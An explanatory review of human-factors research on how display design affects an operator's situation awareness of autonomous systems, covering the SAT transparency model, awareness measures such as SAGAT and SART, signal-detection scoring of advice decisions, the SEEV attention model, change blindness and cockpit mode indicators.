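# How interface design shapes an operator's awareness of an autonomous system's plans and predicted outcomes

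## What an operator needs to know about an autonomous system

An autonomous system is a machine or program that chooses and carries out actions with limited human input. Drones, unmanned ships, self-driving vehicles, automated parts of power plants and AI software agents (AI models that carry out multi-step tasks with tools such as a browser or code editor) are all autonomous to some degree. Most still have an operator, a person who supervises the system or decides on its proposals and usually monitors it only through a display. The display's design therefore affects whether the operator notices what the system plans to do, understands why, and can predict the outcome. Researchers in human factors, the study of how people work with technical systems, have run experiments on these questions for more than thirty years.

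An operator is following a drone on a map as it flies ahead of a supply convoy to look for hazards on the road. Halfway along, the drone turns east without a command. The operator quickly needs to know whether the turn is planned or a fault. If it is planned, the operator needs to know where the new route leads, what prompted it (such as a storm, low fuel or closed airspace), and whether the drone will be back over the road before the convoy gets there. The operator also needs to know whether the drone is waiting for approval or has already set off on the new route. A map that shows only the drone's position provides almost none of this information.

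*Human–Autonomy Teaming* (Lyons, Sycara and colleagues, 2021) mentions an experiment in which participants' compliance with a path-planning program doubled when they could see why it proposed to re-route a drone. An earlier link between how much people trusted the planner and how often they complied also disappeared. One plausible explanation is that people judged the particular re-route rather than relying on their general opinion of the planner. Whether the extra compliance was an improvement depends on how often the planner was right.

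### Situation awareness

The operator needs what is usually called situation awareness. Display researchers take the idea mainly from Mica Endsley, an engineer whose 1995 theory divides it into three levels. Level 1 is perceiving the relevant things in the surroundings, which in the example means noticing the drone's new heading and the cloud on the weather layer. Level 2 is comprehending what those things mean together, which is that the drone is going round a storm and leaving the road unwatched. Level 3 is projecting what will happen in the near future, which is that the convoy will enter a stretch of road that nothing has checked.

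Endsley's levels of situation awareness build on one another. An operator who doesn't notice that a vehicle has turned can't interpret the turn, and one who mistakes a planned detour for a compass failure will wrongly predict where the vehicle will go next.

Endsley's webinar *Supporting Human-AI Teaming* separates awareness of the task, of the machine, and of the teamwork between operator and machine. In the drone case, the weather and the convoy are part of the task, while the drone's fuel, planned route and sensor limits are part of the machine. Teamwork includes who has to approve the detour. An operator can be well informed about one of these and poorly informed about another. For example, an operator may know the storm and the route perfectly and still wait for a prompt that will never come, because the drone already has the authority to re-route itself.

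*Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a National Academies review of research with military operations in mind, points out that fixed roles could once be part of the operator's mental model, the fairly stable picture a person has of how a system works. When responsibility for a task can pass back and forth between person and machine during the work, the operator has to keep track of who holds it. The report adds that operators also need some awareness of their own state, since a tired or overloaded operator may do best to hand a task over.

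### The SAT model

Endsley's theory describes what a person knows but doesn't specify how to design a display. *Situation Awareness–Based Agent Transparency* (Chen, Procci and colleagues, 2014), a technical report from the US Army Research Laboratory, adapts the theory to display design. The report is about transparency, the degree to which an interface lets the operator see what a system is doing, why, and what outcomes it predicts. Its Situation awareness-based Agent Transparency (SAT) model sorts the information on a display into three levels.

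At level 1, the display shows the system's current state, its goals and the actions it proposes. For the drone, these are its position and fuel, its destination and the new route. Level 2 adds the reasoning behind the plan and the constraints and opportunities that shaped it, such as a storm across the old route and a fuel reserve the drone must keep. At level 3, the display shows predicted outcomes. For example, it might show that the drone will be back over the road in twelve minutes, how likely it is to get there before the convoy, and how uncertain that estimate is.

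The resemblance to Endsley's three levels is deliberate, but Chen and colleagues also drew on two other sources. One was a scheme for building software around beliefs (the information a program holds), desires (the goals it pursues) and intentions (the course it has chosen). The other was work by J. D. Lee, a researcher on trust in automation, who argued that operators should be able to see a system's purpose, process and performance. Chen and colleagues illustrate these with an unmanned vehicle. Its purpose might be to detect threats along a route. Its process is what the algorithm actually does, which could be to identify threats within a certain distance or only to watch an area. Its performance includes how reliable it is, for example that it does poorly on some terrain but marks threats accurately with a laser. Lee also wanted the display to show the history of all three, but in simplified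 form, because an operator who has to read everything may take in very little.

In Endsley's theory, a person reaches projection through perception and comprehension. Chen and colleagues instead treat the levels of the SAT model as separate kinds of information, so a designer can leave one out. Their example is an operator short of time, who may decide well enough from the proposed action (level 1) and the predicted outcome (level 3) without reading the reasons. This is possible because the SAT levels describe what is on the screen. An operator who reads "back over the road in twelve minutes" does not have to derive the prediction, but still has to understand the sentence and see why it matters to the convoy.

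A complete display therefore does not guarantee an aware operator. *Designing Intent Communication for Agent-Human Collaboration* (Li, Chiossi and colleagues, 2025) makes this point in a framework for how machines can signal their intentions. The operator's knowledge also depends on when the information arrives, through which sense, where the operator's attention is and what else the task demands.

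Researchers also assign information to the levels differently. Li and colleagues place goals and reasons at level 2, and planned actions and predicted outcomes at level 3. The 2014 model places both goals and proposed actions at level 1. *Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) covers 17 experiments on transparency, eight of which used the SAT model, and cites an earlier review that found experimenters disagreed about which information belongs to which level. Two studies that both credit "level 3" with a benefit may have shown people different information, so it is safer to compare what they displayed than the level numbers they used.

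The usefulness of a system's reasons depends on when the operator sees them. The National Academies committee distinguishes display transparency, which gives the operator a live picture of the system's actions, from explainability, which covers the logic behind an action or recommendation in retrospect. "Storm on planned route" supports awareness when it is shown at the moment of the turn. A page on how the planner trades fuel against weather is better read after the flight, when it can improve the operator's mental model for the next one. The committee expected operators to rely mostly on the live display for decisions in fast-moving work. It also reported a more sceptical view that operators in demanding military settings will have no attention to spare for reviewing the machine, so their understanding will have to come from training and briefings beforehand and debriefings afterwards.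 The committee left that disagreement open for research.

### Information in both directions

In the 2014 model, information flows from the machine to the person. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues (2018), in *Situation awareness-based agent transparency and human-autonomy teaming effectiveness*, extended it to two-way communication as the Dynamic SAT model. Their reasoning is that an operator often has information the machine lacks. Suppose the display shows that a plan rests on three constraints, and the operator has an intelligence report that makes the third irrelevant. The operator can then tell the system to drop that constraint and get a better plan. If the display didn't show the constraints, the operator might never learn that an unnecessary one was making the plan worse.

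The extension also links plan, reasons and predictions in loops, so that a change in one changes the others. Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues illustrate this with an imaginary vehicle that has to visit a tree and then a sign. Choosing the tree determines which constraints are relevant and which outcomes the vehicle predicts, and an obstruction on the way alters the prediction. The vehicle uses that experience to pick a route to the sign that avoids the obstruction, but gets stuck in a mud puddle. Its position no longer matches its prediction, so it replans with the new goal of getting out of the mud. A person supervising the vehicle could step in at any point by changing the plan, questioning the reasoning or correcting the prediction. A display therefore has to update all three together, because showing a new route beside an old reason would mislead the operator more than showing the new route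 alone.

Under the 2018 model, a transparent interface should also make clear which tasks belong to the operator, which to the machine and which need both. All this was still a proposal. The Army experiments that Chen, Lakhmani and colleagues review tested how people benefit from information about the machine. The benefit of a return channel from operator to machine remained a question for later studies.

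### Seeing into the machine and seeing through it

"Transparency" has another meaning in the same literature, nearly the reverse of the one in the SAT model. Van de Merwe and colleagues call the SAT model's meaning "seeing-into" and the other "seeing-through". A person who steers a remote robot by hand wants to see through the machinery. With little delay, good feedback and an immersive picture, the operator can handle distant objects as if there were no automation in between. To see into a machine, the operator needs it to be conspicuous, with its actions, reasons and next steps in view. Van de Merwe and colleagues remark that "apparent" might be the better word for this sense.

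While an operator steers a drone by its onboard camera, the interface should keep the machinery out of the operator's way. If the drone picks its own course later in the same flight, the operator needs to see how the machinery is working. The SAT model and the experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues collected address this second need.

### What the operator is there to do

How much an operator needs to see also depends on what they can do about it. Van de Merwe and colleagues found three operator roles in their 17 experiments, published between 2000 and early 2021.

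In six of the experiments, participants judged a system's proposals. People in the role of air traffic controllers accepted or rejected automated advice for keeping aircraft apart. Airline pilots working as ground operators checked the alternative landing sites that a planning program recommended for flights that could not land at their destination. In other experiments, participants picked the best plan for defending a base with unmanned vehicles. In all these tasks the system waits for a person to decide, so the display can present reasons and predictions at that point, and the operator can use them to answer a specific question.

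In five experiments, participants supervised automation and intervened when necessary. Licensed nuclear operators, for example, monitored an automated plant and stepped in when the automation was interrupted. In a much smaller task, participants put a simple robot back on its track each time it strayed. The system does not pause for an operator in this role, and much of the work is noticing when a decision is needed.

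In the remaining six experiments, participants only watched a self-driving car, an automated wingman that countered missile threats, or a robot that accompanied a squad of soldiers. They never needed to intervene. Such studies can show what people understood, but not whether that understanding would have led them to do the right thing.

The drone's operator could occupy any of these roles, perhaps all of them on one flight. If the drone asks for approval of the detour, the operator is judging a proposal. If it turns at once but the operator can overrule it, the operator is supervising. If the radio link drops to a one-way feed, the operator can only watch. Someone assigned to supervise can, in practice, be doing little more than watching. The National Academies committee describes operations so fast, or so full of data, that nobody expects a person to catch an error before it happens, and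 the operator can at most switch the automation off or change its behaviour afterwards.

Van de Merwe and colleagues judged the evidence for transparency promising for people who respond to a system's proposals or supervise it, but did not extend that conclusion to people who only monitor it. Some caution is warranted because 12 of the 17 studies they reviewed used participants who were not experts in the work, typically students or local residents, and the studies ranged from 10 to 176 participants.

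### Accepting and refusing advice

When the operator judges a proposal, the proposal can be correct or wrong and the operator can accept or refuse it, which gives four possible outcomes. Chen and colleagues name these outcomes using terms from signal detection theory, a mathematical account of how people tell signals from noise.

| | Operator accepts | Operator refuses |
|---|---|---|
| Advice is correct | Hit | Miss |
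| Advice is wrong | False alarm | Correct rejection |

The label "false alarm" is slightly confusing because it refers here to the operator's mistake, whether or not an alarm sounded. Human-factors researchers also call this mistake misuse of automation, and they call a miss disuse. Chen and colleagues add a case that isn't in the table, in which the operator rejects wrong advice but replaces it with something that is also wrong. For example, an operator might veto a detour into a storm but then send the drone into closed airspace.

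An example shows why the outcomes need separate counts. Suppose a planner makes ten proposals and eight are correct. An operator who accepts all ten makes eight right choices, with eight hits and no correct rejections, and could do so without looking at the screen. A second operator accepts seven of the correct proposals and rejects both wrong ones, making nine right choices. Counting only acceptances, ten against seven, might suggest that the first operator worked better with the machine. But the second operator has greater sensitivity, the ability to tell correct advice from wrong. Accepting everything reflects a strong agreement bias, a general tendency to accept advice whatever its quality.

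The doubled compliance in the re-routing experiment is hard to interpret for the same reason. Compliance combines hits and false alarms, so by itself it cannot distinguish people who understood the planner's reasons from people who were merely reassured that it had some. Trust is no better as a measure. Chen and colleagues do not expect trust to rise with transparency, because people should trust a system less if a display reveals that it is unreliable.

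### Is situation awareness an explanation?

Much of this research assumes that better awareness produces better decisions. Flach (1995), in *Situation Awareness*, warned that this assumption easily becomes circular. If an operator lets the drone wander off and the convoy drives into danger, researchers may blame a loss of situation awareness when their only evidence of that loss is that the operator let the drone wander off. Flach wrote that the concept, used this way, is "a simple, easy-to-understand wrong answer" that will get in the way of research. He accepted it as a description of something that happens to people at work, and thought that using it this way invites researchers to look for the real causal links between a system's design and how well people perform with it.

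In *Situation Awareness Misconceptions and Misunderstandings* (2015), Endsley argues that later objections to the three-level model rest on misreadings of it. That may well answer the objections, but Flach's warning is about a habit of explanation that people can fall into even when the model is sound. Researchers can avoid this habit by measuring awareness separately from performance, for instance by asking the operator in the middle of the task where the drone is heading. The National Academies committee cites a meta-analysis in which Endsley found 47 studies where situation awareness predicted performance. This doesn't establish that awareness improves performance, since a more skilled or better rested operator could do well on both.

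## How researchers measure what a display conveys

The most direct way to find out what an operator knows during a task is to stop the task and ask. Endsley's Situation Awareness Global Assessment Technique (SAGAT) does this in a simulator. *Measuring Situation Awareness* (Moens, Lydon and colleagues, 2026) combines 14 reviews covering 38 measuring tools and at least 477 studies, and finds stronger evidence for SAGAT than for any other tool.

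### Stopping the task

To compare two displays for the convoy's drone, an experimenter first works out what the operator needs to know and writes questions about it that have definite right answers. The operator supervises the mission for at least three minutes before the simulator freezes without warning and the screen goes blank. The operator then has up to two minutes to answer 10 to 15 questions from memory, and the mission resumes where it stopped. The simulator freezes two or more times in total, at random intervals of three to six minutes, so that the operator can't prepare. The experimenter scores each answer against what was true in the simulation when it froze. Moens and colleagues recommend these timings, along with a few practice trials and a separate score for each level of awareness.

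For the drone's detour, the questions might look like this:

| Level of awareness | Question about the drone's plan | What a right answer requires |
|---|---|---|
| Perception | Which waypoint is the drone flying towards? | Noticing the new route |
| Comprehension | Why did the drone leave the road? | Connecting the turn with the storm |
| Projection | Where will the convoy be when the drone gets back to the road? | Combining the drone's return time with the convoy's speed |

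The projection question is deliberately indirect. If one of the displays reads "back over the road in twelve minutes", an operator could answer "When will the drone be back?" by remembering the text. The direct question would almost guarantee a higher score for that display than for one without the prediction, and the result would show only that operators can read and remember text.

Researchers often don't follow the procedure fully. In a 2022 flight-simulator experiment, *The effect of working memory training on situation awareness*, pilots turned away from the displays to answer 38 questions over six freezes. But the freezes came at fixed points, after each part of the flight test, and the experimenters added all the answers into a single score, which can't show whether a pilot had trouble noticing information or predicting what would happen next.

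SAGAT also misses information that operators don't memorise because they can look it up at a glance. It is impractical where nobody can safely pause the work. The questions may also change the awareness they are meant to measure, since an operator who has just had to explain one turn may watch more closely for the reason behind the next. Moens and colleagues found evidence that the pauses don't harm performance, but consider their effect on awareness an open question.

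### Asking while the task runs

Real-time probes test the operator's awareness without freezing the mission. In the best-known version, the Situation Present Assessment Method (SPAM), the experimenter asks one question at a time while the mission continues and the display stays visible. The operator can wait for a convenient moment to answer. The experimenter records whether the answer is right and how quickly it comes, because someone who already knows the drone's destination, or knows exactly where to look for it, should answer sooner than someone who has to search.

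SPAM arguably suits display research better than a memory test does, because a good display should spare people from memorising information. However, a slow answer may mean that the operator is busy rather than unaware. Operators can also wait for a quiet spell before answering, so the experimenter learns least about the hectic moments when awareness is most likely to fail. Answering the questions is also an extra task. Moens and colleagues cite a comparison in which 6 of 15 studies found that SPAM harmed performance or raised workload, while none of 11 studies found such harm from SAGAT.

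*A Systematic Review and Meta-Analysis of Direct Objective Measures of Situation Awareness* (Endsley, 2021) compared SAGAT and SPAM. According to Moens and colleagues' meta-review, SAGAT detected a difference that researchers had theoretical reasons to expect in 85.5% of 152 studies, and in 94% of the 64 studies that used it as intended. SPAM did so in 64%. Endsley invented SAGAT and so is not its ideal judge, though Moens and colleagues are somewhat reassured that many independent teams ran the original studies. The criterion also counts a measure as successful when it confirms what researchers expected, and some of those expectations may have been wrong.

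### Asking operators to rate themselves

The Situation Awareness Rating Technique (SART) is much cheaper. After the trial, the operator rates about ten statements on seven-point scales. They cover the demand the situation placed on attention, the supply of attention the operator had available, and how well the operator understood what was going on. The usual score is

SART = understanding − (demand − supply)

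Two of the three terms, demand and supply, are therefore closer to workload than to awareness. In a 2024 flight-simulator experiment, *The effects of a dual task on gaze behavior*, the average self-rated score of pilots with few flying hours fell from 21.5 when they only had to fly to 18.0 when they also had a second task. Rated demand rose from 6.3 to 10.7 and rated supply from 17.7 to 19.3. Together these changes account for about four-fifths of the drop, and the change in rated understanding was not statistically significant. The pilots may have lost some awareness, but the drop mostly reflects how busy they felt.

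Awareness often falls as workload rises. Endsley, Dixon and colleagues (2024), in *Divergence in situation awareness and workload*, found that awareness fell by about 20% as workload rose among people running an inspection with unmanned vehicles. An awareness rating that partly reflects workload can therefore move in the right direction only because workload changed. Such a rating will mislead researchers when a display improves understanding but takes effort to read.

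SART and SAGAT can give different results for the same people using the same display. Roth, Schulte and colleagues (2020), in *Transparency for a Workload-Adaptive Cognitive Agent in a Manned–Unmanned Teaming Application*, tested a more transparent interface for a software assistant that helps a helicopter crew plan and carry out missions with unmanned vehicles. SAGAT scores showed a benefit, but SART scores did not. Van de Merwe and colleagues suggest that SART may reflect people's confidence in their awareness more than the awareness itself.

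Moens and colleagues describe an experiment that gives some direct support for that suggestion. People filled in another questionnaire, which asked them about the situation and how sure they were of each answer. SART scores rose with people's confidence and fell with their accuracy. That is only one experiment, but most studies that compared SART with SAGAT or SPAM found no significant correlation. People also tend to rate their awareness higher after a trial that went well, even if it went well largely by luck.

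The same split appears in Vogl, Atchley and colleagues (2025), in *Designing Adaptive Automation for Aviation*. Twenty-four US Army aviators did a desktop task in four ten-minute blocks, tracking a moving target, watching warning lights, answering radio calls and managing fuel. Simulated automation could take over any of these jobs. In half the blocks, an extra panel showed the operator's estimated workload and the thresholds at which the automation would step in or hand a job back. SAGAT comprehension scores were lower with the panel (averaging about 0.70 out of 1, versus 0.78 without it), but projection scores were higher (0.63 versus 0.29). Both differences were statistically significant, but none of the three SART scales differed significantly between the displays.

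Vogl and colleagues write that hiding the panel improved projection, but the averages they print point the other way. Their example of a projection question asked how many seconds remained until the next workload prompt, which appeared every 30 seconds as part of the experiment. Someone could answer that well without knowing what the automation was about to do. SAGAT scoring is objective, but what it measures depends on the questions researchers choose.

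Self-ratings are still useful because they measure the operator's confidence. An operator who wrongly feels sure of the drone's plan has little reason to check it, so a display that raises confidence without raising accuracy may be worse than one that raises neither. An experimenter needs both self-ratings and accuracy scores to detect this.

### Following the eyes

An eye tracker usually uses a camera to follow the operator's pupils, and software works out which part of the screen they are looking at. Vogl and colleagues' tracker did this 150 times a second. Researchers use the recording to calculate how often the operator's eyes stop on the route line, how long they stay there, and how soon they return. They can collect this data throughout the task without interrupting it.

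Eye tracking shows where people looked, which is at best evidence of perception. An operator can stare at a route line without understanding why it bends. Moens and colleagues describe a review that included ten studies that used both eye tracking and SAGAT or a variant of it. Only four found a significant correlation between the scores and any eye measure. Workload and emotion also affect eye movements.

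Long or frequent looks are also ambiguous. Vogl and colleagues counted repeated glances at the tracking and fuel tasks as a sign of good awareness, but counted time spent looking at a task under automated control as a sign of low trust. Either interpretation would be reasonable for an operator who keeps checking an automated fuel system. Brain recordings might eventually reveal more about comprehension and projection. All three studies of electrical brain activity in Moens and colleagues' meta-review found correlations with probe scores, but that is a very small number of studies.

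### Scoring decisions on advice

Good awareness doesn't guarantee good decisions. *Antecedents and outcome of situation awareness* (2026), a meta-analysis of 87 studies, found only a moderate association between awareness and task performance. When the operator decides on the system's proposals, researchers can score those decisions directly.

Researchers start from the hit rate, the share of correct advice that the operator accepts, and the false-alarm rate, the share of wrong advice that the operator accepts. The false-alarm rate equals one minus the correct rejection rate. In signal detection theory, each proposal gives the operator an impression of how good it is. Correct advice makes a better impression on average, but impressions vary, so those of correct and wrong advice form two overlapping bell curves. The operator accepts every proposal whose impression is above some cut-off.

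Sensitivity, written d′, is the distance between the peaks of the two curves in standard deviations. Bias, written c, is the position of the cut-off relative to the midpoint between them:

d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate)

c = −½ × [z(hit rate) + z(false-alarm rate)]

The function z turns a proportion into a position on the standard bell curve, so z(0.5) is 0, z(0.8) is 0.84 and z(0.4) is −0.25. A negative c means the operator leans towards accepting, which is the agreement bias.

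Suppose a planner makes 100 proposals, of which 80 are correct, and operators use it with one of three invented displays:

| | Hit rate | Correct rejection rate | d′ | c | Right decisions | Wrong advice accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain display | 80% | 60% | 1.09 | −0.29 | 76 | 8 of 20 |
| Display with reasons | 90% | 60% | 1.53 | −0.51 | 84 | 8 of 20 |
| Display with error warnings | 80% | 75% | 1.52 | −0.08 | 79 | 5 of 20 |

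Adding reasons raises sensitivity from 1.09 to 1.53 and accuracy from 76% to 84%, so operators have become better at telling good advice from bad. The whole gain comes from accepting more of the correct advice, and they still accept 40% of the wrong advice. With the error-warning display, sensitivity is almost the same as with reasons and operators make fewer right decisions overall, but they accept five wrong proposals instead of eight. That display is the better choice if accepting a wrong proposal is more than about 2.7 times as harmful as refusing a correct one, which is plausible when the proposal could send a drone into a storm.

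Experiments have found a pattern similar to the one for the display with reasons. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues (2025) had students choose between two unmanned vehicles for each of 150 missions, with advice that was right 80% of the time. In their first experiment, with 73 students, a fuller display raised the hit rate from 88% to 92% and moved c from −0.30 to −0.48, but did not reliably change correct rejections or d′. Pooled results from six experiments with the same kind of task also show gains in hits but not in correct rejections.

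Wrong advice is rarer than correct advice, so researchers measure responses to it less precisely. In the second experiment by Tatasciore and colleagues, students completed 50 missions with each display, and the advice was wrong in only ten of them. A single decision therefore changes a student's correct rejection rate by ten percentage points.

A student who accepts every proposal also has no calculable d′, because z of 100% is infinite. Tatasciore and colleagues used a standard correction that counts half a refusal in such cases, which turns 40 hits out of 40 into 39.5 and ten false alarms out of ten into 9.5. With this correction, a student who accepted all 50 proposals without looking would get a d′ of about 0.60, although the true figure is zero. Displays that encourage agreement will produce more such students, so the raw hit and false-alarm rates behind any reported gain in sensitivity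 are worth checking.

### What changed between the displays

Even a perfect measure can't show which part of a display caused an effect if several parts changed at once. In all 17 experiments that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, each fuller display included everything on the one before it. A typical series shows the plan, then the plan with reasons, then the plan with reasons and predictions. If operators do best with the last display, the predictions may have helped by themselves, or only because the reasons made them understandable. Such a series can't distinguish between these explanations because no operator saw predictions without reasons.

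The fuller display in Tatasciore and colleagues' experiments marked which vehicle was better on each capability, added bar graphs of how the planner had calculated the scores, and outlined the better bar in green. Students may have worked through the calculations or simply counted the green outlines.

Cumulative designs also make failures hard to interpret. Bhaskara (2017), in *The Operationalisation of Agent Transparency*, reviewed five early experiments, only one of which measured situation awareness. In that experiment, showing reasons and predictions improved awareness, but the benefit disappeared when the display also showed uncertainty. Bhaskara took this as a sign that too much information may overwhelm operators. But the uncertainty symbols may equally have been confusing enough to reduce awareness even if shown alone.

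Researchers can address this by varying each element separately. If reasons, predictions and uncertainty are each either present or absent, this takes eight displays and many more trials than most laboratories can run. Starting from the full display and removing one element at a time takes only four displays. Vogl and colleagues varied the extra panel and the way control changed hands independently, so they could separate the effects of the two. But they didn't vary the panel's contents separately. It included controls for adjusting the automation as well as information about it, and operators may have been using the controls rather than reading.

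### Students and short sessions

The earlier review showed that most participants in this research were not experts in the work. This limits the conclusions more than the measures. SAGAT picks up expected differences about equally well whether or not participants are experienced, but a professional may learn nothing new from a display that helps a student. The display may also help a professional more, because someone who knows the work can spot a bad reason when the display gives one. The student data don't show which is more likely.

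Practice alone can change the result. In Tatasciore and colleagues' second experiment, the displays made no difference to sensitivity among students using them in the first block, but sensitivity was higher with the fuller display among those using them in the third and last block. An experiment that stopped after one block would have missed this benefit. Their sessions lasted two and a half hours, including training, and nobody knows what effect a month of use would have.

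Recruiting professionals solves only part of this problem. Vogl and colleagues' aviators had an average of about 2,590 flight hours, but they learned the desktop task and its automation on the day of the experiment. Automation also makes mistakes unusually often in laboratory tasks. Tatasciore and colleagues' students received wrong advice on one mission in five and found out after every mission whether they had chosen correctly. An operator whose system fails once in several months gets far less practice at catching failures, and a two-hour experiment cannot reproduce such long gaps between them.

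## How layout and visual emphasis decide what is noticed

Suppose small text in the top corner of the screen for the convoy's drone reads ROUTE while the drone follows the planned road and AVOID once it starts steering around an obstacle by itself. These words name the drone's mode, an internal setting that determines how a system responds to a given input. The operator needs to know when the mode changes, but may miss the new word even though it is on the screen. People see fine detail only in a small area around the point they are looking at, and the operator may keep looking at the camera picture for the next twenty seconds.

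### Where the eyes go

The psychologist Christopher Wickens and several colleagues developed the SEEV model to predict how people divide their looking between the parts of a display. The letters stand for salience, effort, expectancy and value. Wickens, Hooey and colleagues (2009), in *Identifying Black Swans in NextGen*, describe the four as additive, each with a weight that researchers can adjust:

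attraction of an area = (s × salience) − (ef × effort) + (ex × expectancy) + (v × value)

Salience is how strongly an area stands out, which depends mostly on its contrast with the background. Effort counts against an area and grows with the distance the eyes have to travel to reach it. Expectancy is how likely something new is to appear in the area, so areas that change often have high expectancy. Value is the priority of the task the area serves, multiplied by the area's relevance to that task.

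An operator guided only by expectancy and value would look most often where new information is likely and important. Salience and effort distort that pattern unless the designer makes important information conspicuous and places it near where people already look. The table below gives example scores for the drone's screen when the operator is looking at the camera picture. The values are invented and range from 0 to 1, and every weight is 1. The last column assumes that each area's share of the operator's looks is proportional to its attraction.

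| Area | Salience | Effort | Expectancy | Value | Attraction | Share of looks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Camera picture | 0.6 | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 2.1 | 50% |
| Map | 0.4 | 0.2 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 1.5 | 36% |
| Mode line | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 14% |

The mode line has the highest value of the three areas but gets a seventh of the looks, because it is faint, far away and rarely changes. If the designer moves it to the edge of the camera picture, the effort of looking at it falls to 0.1 and its share of looks rises to 22%.

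SEEV describes quite well where people look on average. Wickens and colleagues report that it accounted for more than 90% of the variation in how pilots divided their looking time in small-aircraft simulators, and for 75% in a simulated Boeing 747 cockpit. But an average is little help in predicting whether someone will notice a particular change at a particular moment.

### Change blindness

A change on a screen usually produces a flicker or movement that people can detect even at the edge of their view. Operators can miss this signal if they are looking elsewhere or if other things on the screen are moving too. They can then discover the change only by comparing the screen with how they remember it. Psychologists call the failure to notice such changes "change blindness".

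Busy displays make changes harder to notice. *Now you see it, now you don't* tested pilots with a flicker method, which typically alternates a picture with an altered copy, with a brief blank between them to hide the moment of change. Some pilots viewed a synthetic-vision display, which draws the terrain behind the flight instruments. They typically took seven seconds longer to spot the change, and made more errors, than with a conventional display.

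Wickens and colleagues pooled 25 flight-simulator studies to find out how often pilots miss unexpected events, such as an aircraft in the line of travel, a runway that was not clear or a warning light in the cockpit. Pilots missed 32% of these events on average. They missed 50% of first surprises outside the window but only 23% of later ones, presumably because they had come to expect more after the first.

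One of the comparisons concerns a display that shows a plan. A highway-in-the-sky display draws the intended flight path as a road or tunnel for the pilot to follow. Pilots using one missed 55% of truly surprising events outside the window, against 33% for pilots without one. The picture is so good at guiding the aircraft that it holds the pilot's eyes. (Studies of first surprises also used this display more often than studies of later ones, which exaggerates the effect of expectancy.)

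Wickens and colleagues then tried to predict these miss rates with N-SEEV, an extension of the model that adds an event to the scene. If the simulated eye doesn't reach the event within 7.5 seconds, the event counts as missed. Across six conditions, predicted and actual miss rates correlated at 0.73, and every prediction was within 14 percentage points of the actual rate. Six conditions are very few, and the 7.5-second limit was chosen only because it fitted the data best. The model is probably more useful for ruling out a poor layout before anyone builds it than for forecasting how many events operators will miss.

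### Making a change stand out

People can pick out some visual features, which researchers call pre-attentive, before they start to search deliberately. A single red symbol seems to stand out however many grey ones surround it, and differences in size, brightness and movement can have the same effect. These features work by contrast, so a designer can use each for only a few things. If a map has thirty red symbols, the operator has to search through them to find the one they need.

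Colour is also much less effective when the operator is looking elsewhere. *Attentional costs and failures in air traffic control notifications* compared five ways of drawing attention to an aircraft on a large screen while people did a supervisory task. Colour, even animated colour, worked less well than movement. People sometimes missed alerts altogether, but never when a pulsating box or concentric circles marked the aircraft, or when the background changed in opacity. The circles and the background change interfered with the task, but the pulsating box did not.

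### Putting together what the operator must combine

Emphasis helps operators notice a single item, but they often have to combine several. A fuel reading of 31% means little until the operator knows that the flight home takes 28%. If the second figure is on another page, the operator has to remember the first while looking for it. Under the proximity compatibility principle, which Wickens and the psychologist Melody Carswell set out in 1995, a display should group information that the operator must combine and separate items that need attention on their own, because nearby items make it harder to concentrate on one.

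An interface can group related information by placing it side by side, giving it the same colour, joining it with a line or merging it into one graphic. On a fuel bar with a mark at 28%, for example, the operator can see how the fuel level compares with that figure without working it out. *Visualization Techniques for Transparent Human‒Agent Interface Designs* (Cha, Barnes and Chen, 2019) describes a larger example, a 2007 petrochemical display that grouped information by physical equipment, function and task. Operators performed better and were better at diagnosing faults with it than with the existing display.

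An experiment with a simulated surveillance drone allows a rough comparison between grouping and emphasis. Kaber's 2018 slides, *Utility of Automation Function Transparency and Usability in Supervisory Control*, report on 48 people with no experience of supervising drones, who each used one of three interfaces. The plainest showed only the current value of each system reading, such as altitude, so people had to look up the normal range in a document. The second also showed the range beside the value, and the third added an alert icon whenever a value left its range.

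| | Value only | Value beside normal range | Value, range and alert icon |
|---|---|---|---|
| Warnings detected | 81.0% | 91.7% | 95.1% |
| Time to detect a warning | 9.7 s | 9.8 s | 4.1 s |
| Correct answers about the drone and mission | 82% | 91% | 95% |

Showing the normal range beside the value helped people catch more warnings, but no sooner. Adding the icon made them much quicker, but the further rise in warnings caught was not statistically significant. This is plausibly because the range helps someone who is already looking at the reading, while the icon draws their attention to it. However, the interfaces also differed in their maps, menus and alarm messages, and these differences may have given people more time to watch the readings. The knowledge scores also need some caution because one question asked for the normal range of the drone's altitude, which two of the three interfaces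 displayed.

### Mode indicators in the cockpit

An airliner's mode indicator is a row of short text labels, typically at the top of the screen that also shows speed, altitude and the aircraft's tilt. The labels name the modes currently controlling speed, direction and vertical path. In *What's it doing now?*, a talk on research at Boeing, Mumaw (2000) listed two worries about this arrangement: pilots select modes on a panel away from the labels that confirm them, and some modes change without any action by the pilot. For example, an autopilot climbing towards a selected altitude switches by itself to a mode for levelling off.

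In the 1990s, Nadine Sarter and David Woods studied pilots and cockpit automation and described what they called "automation surprises." The system can switch modes because of a sensor reading or a built-in rule, and give the crew little feedback. A pilot who has lost track of the mode can then make the wrong input, or fail to make a necessary one, and learn of the mistake when the aircraft does something unexpected.

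Sarter (2024), in *Flight Crew Visual Scanning Techniques on Transport Category Aircraft*, reviews eye-tracking studies of how pilots watch these labels. In one 2006 study, twelve professional pilots flew from Amsterdam to London in a Boeing 737 simulator, and the modes changed 418 times. The pilots looked at the labels within ten seconds of 47% of the changes and between ten and twenty seconds after another 13%. They never looked at the labels for the remaining 40%. Whether the pilot or the automation had caused the change made no significant difference. This is some evidence against the view that uncommanded changes are the main problem, although a pilot who has just pressed the button has less need to check.

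In a 2007 experiment by Sarter, Mumaw and Wickens, twenty experienced pilots flew a Boeing 747 simulator for an hour and spent 2.5% of the time looking at the mode labels. A label that rarely changes needs few looks, so a low share is not necessarily a fault. The share also varies between studies. In a 2015 NASA simulation with two-pilot crews, at least one pilot was looking at the labels for about 12% of the flight.

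More worryingly, even the pilots in the 747 experiment who looked at the labels almost never noticed when one was wrong. Three times during the flight, the experimenters replaced a label with one that was wrong for the situation, without changing how the aircraft flew. Each time, between ten and twelve of the twenty pilots looked at the labels, but only one pilot noticed anything wrong, and only once.

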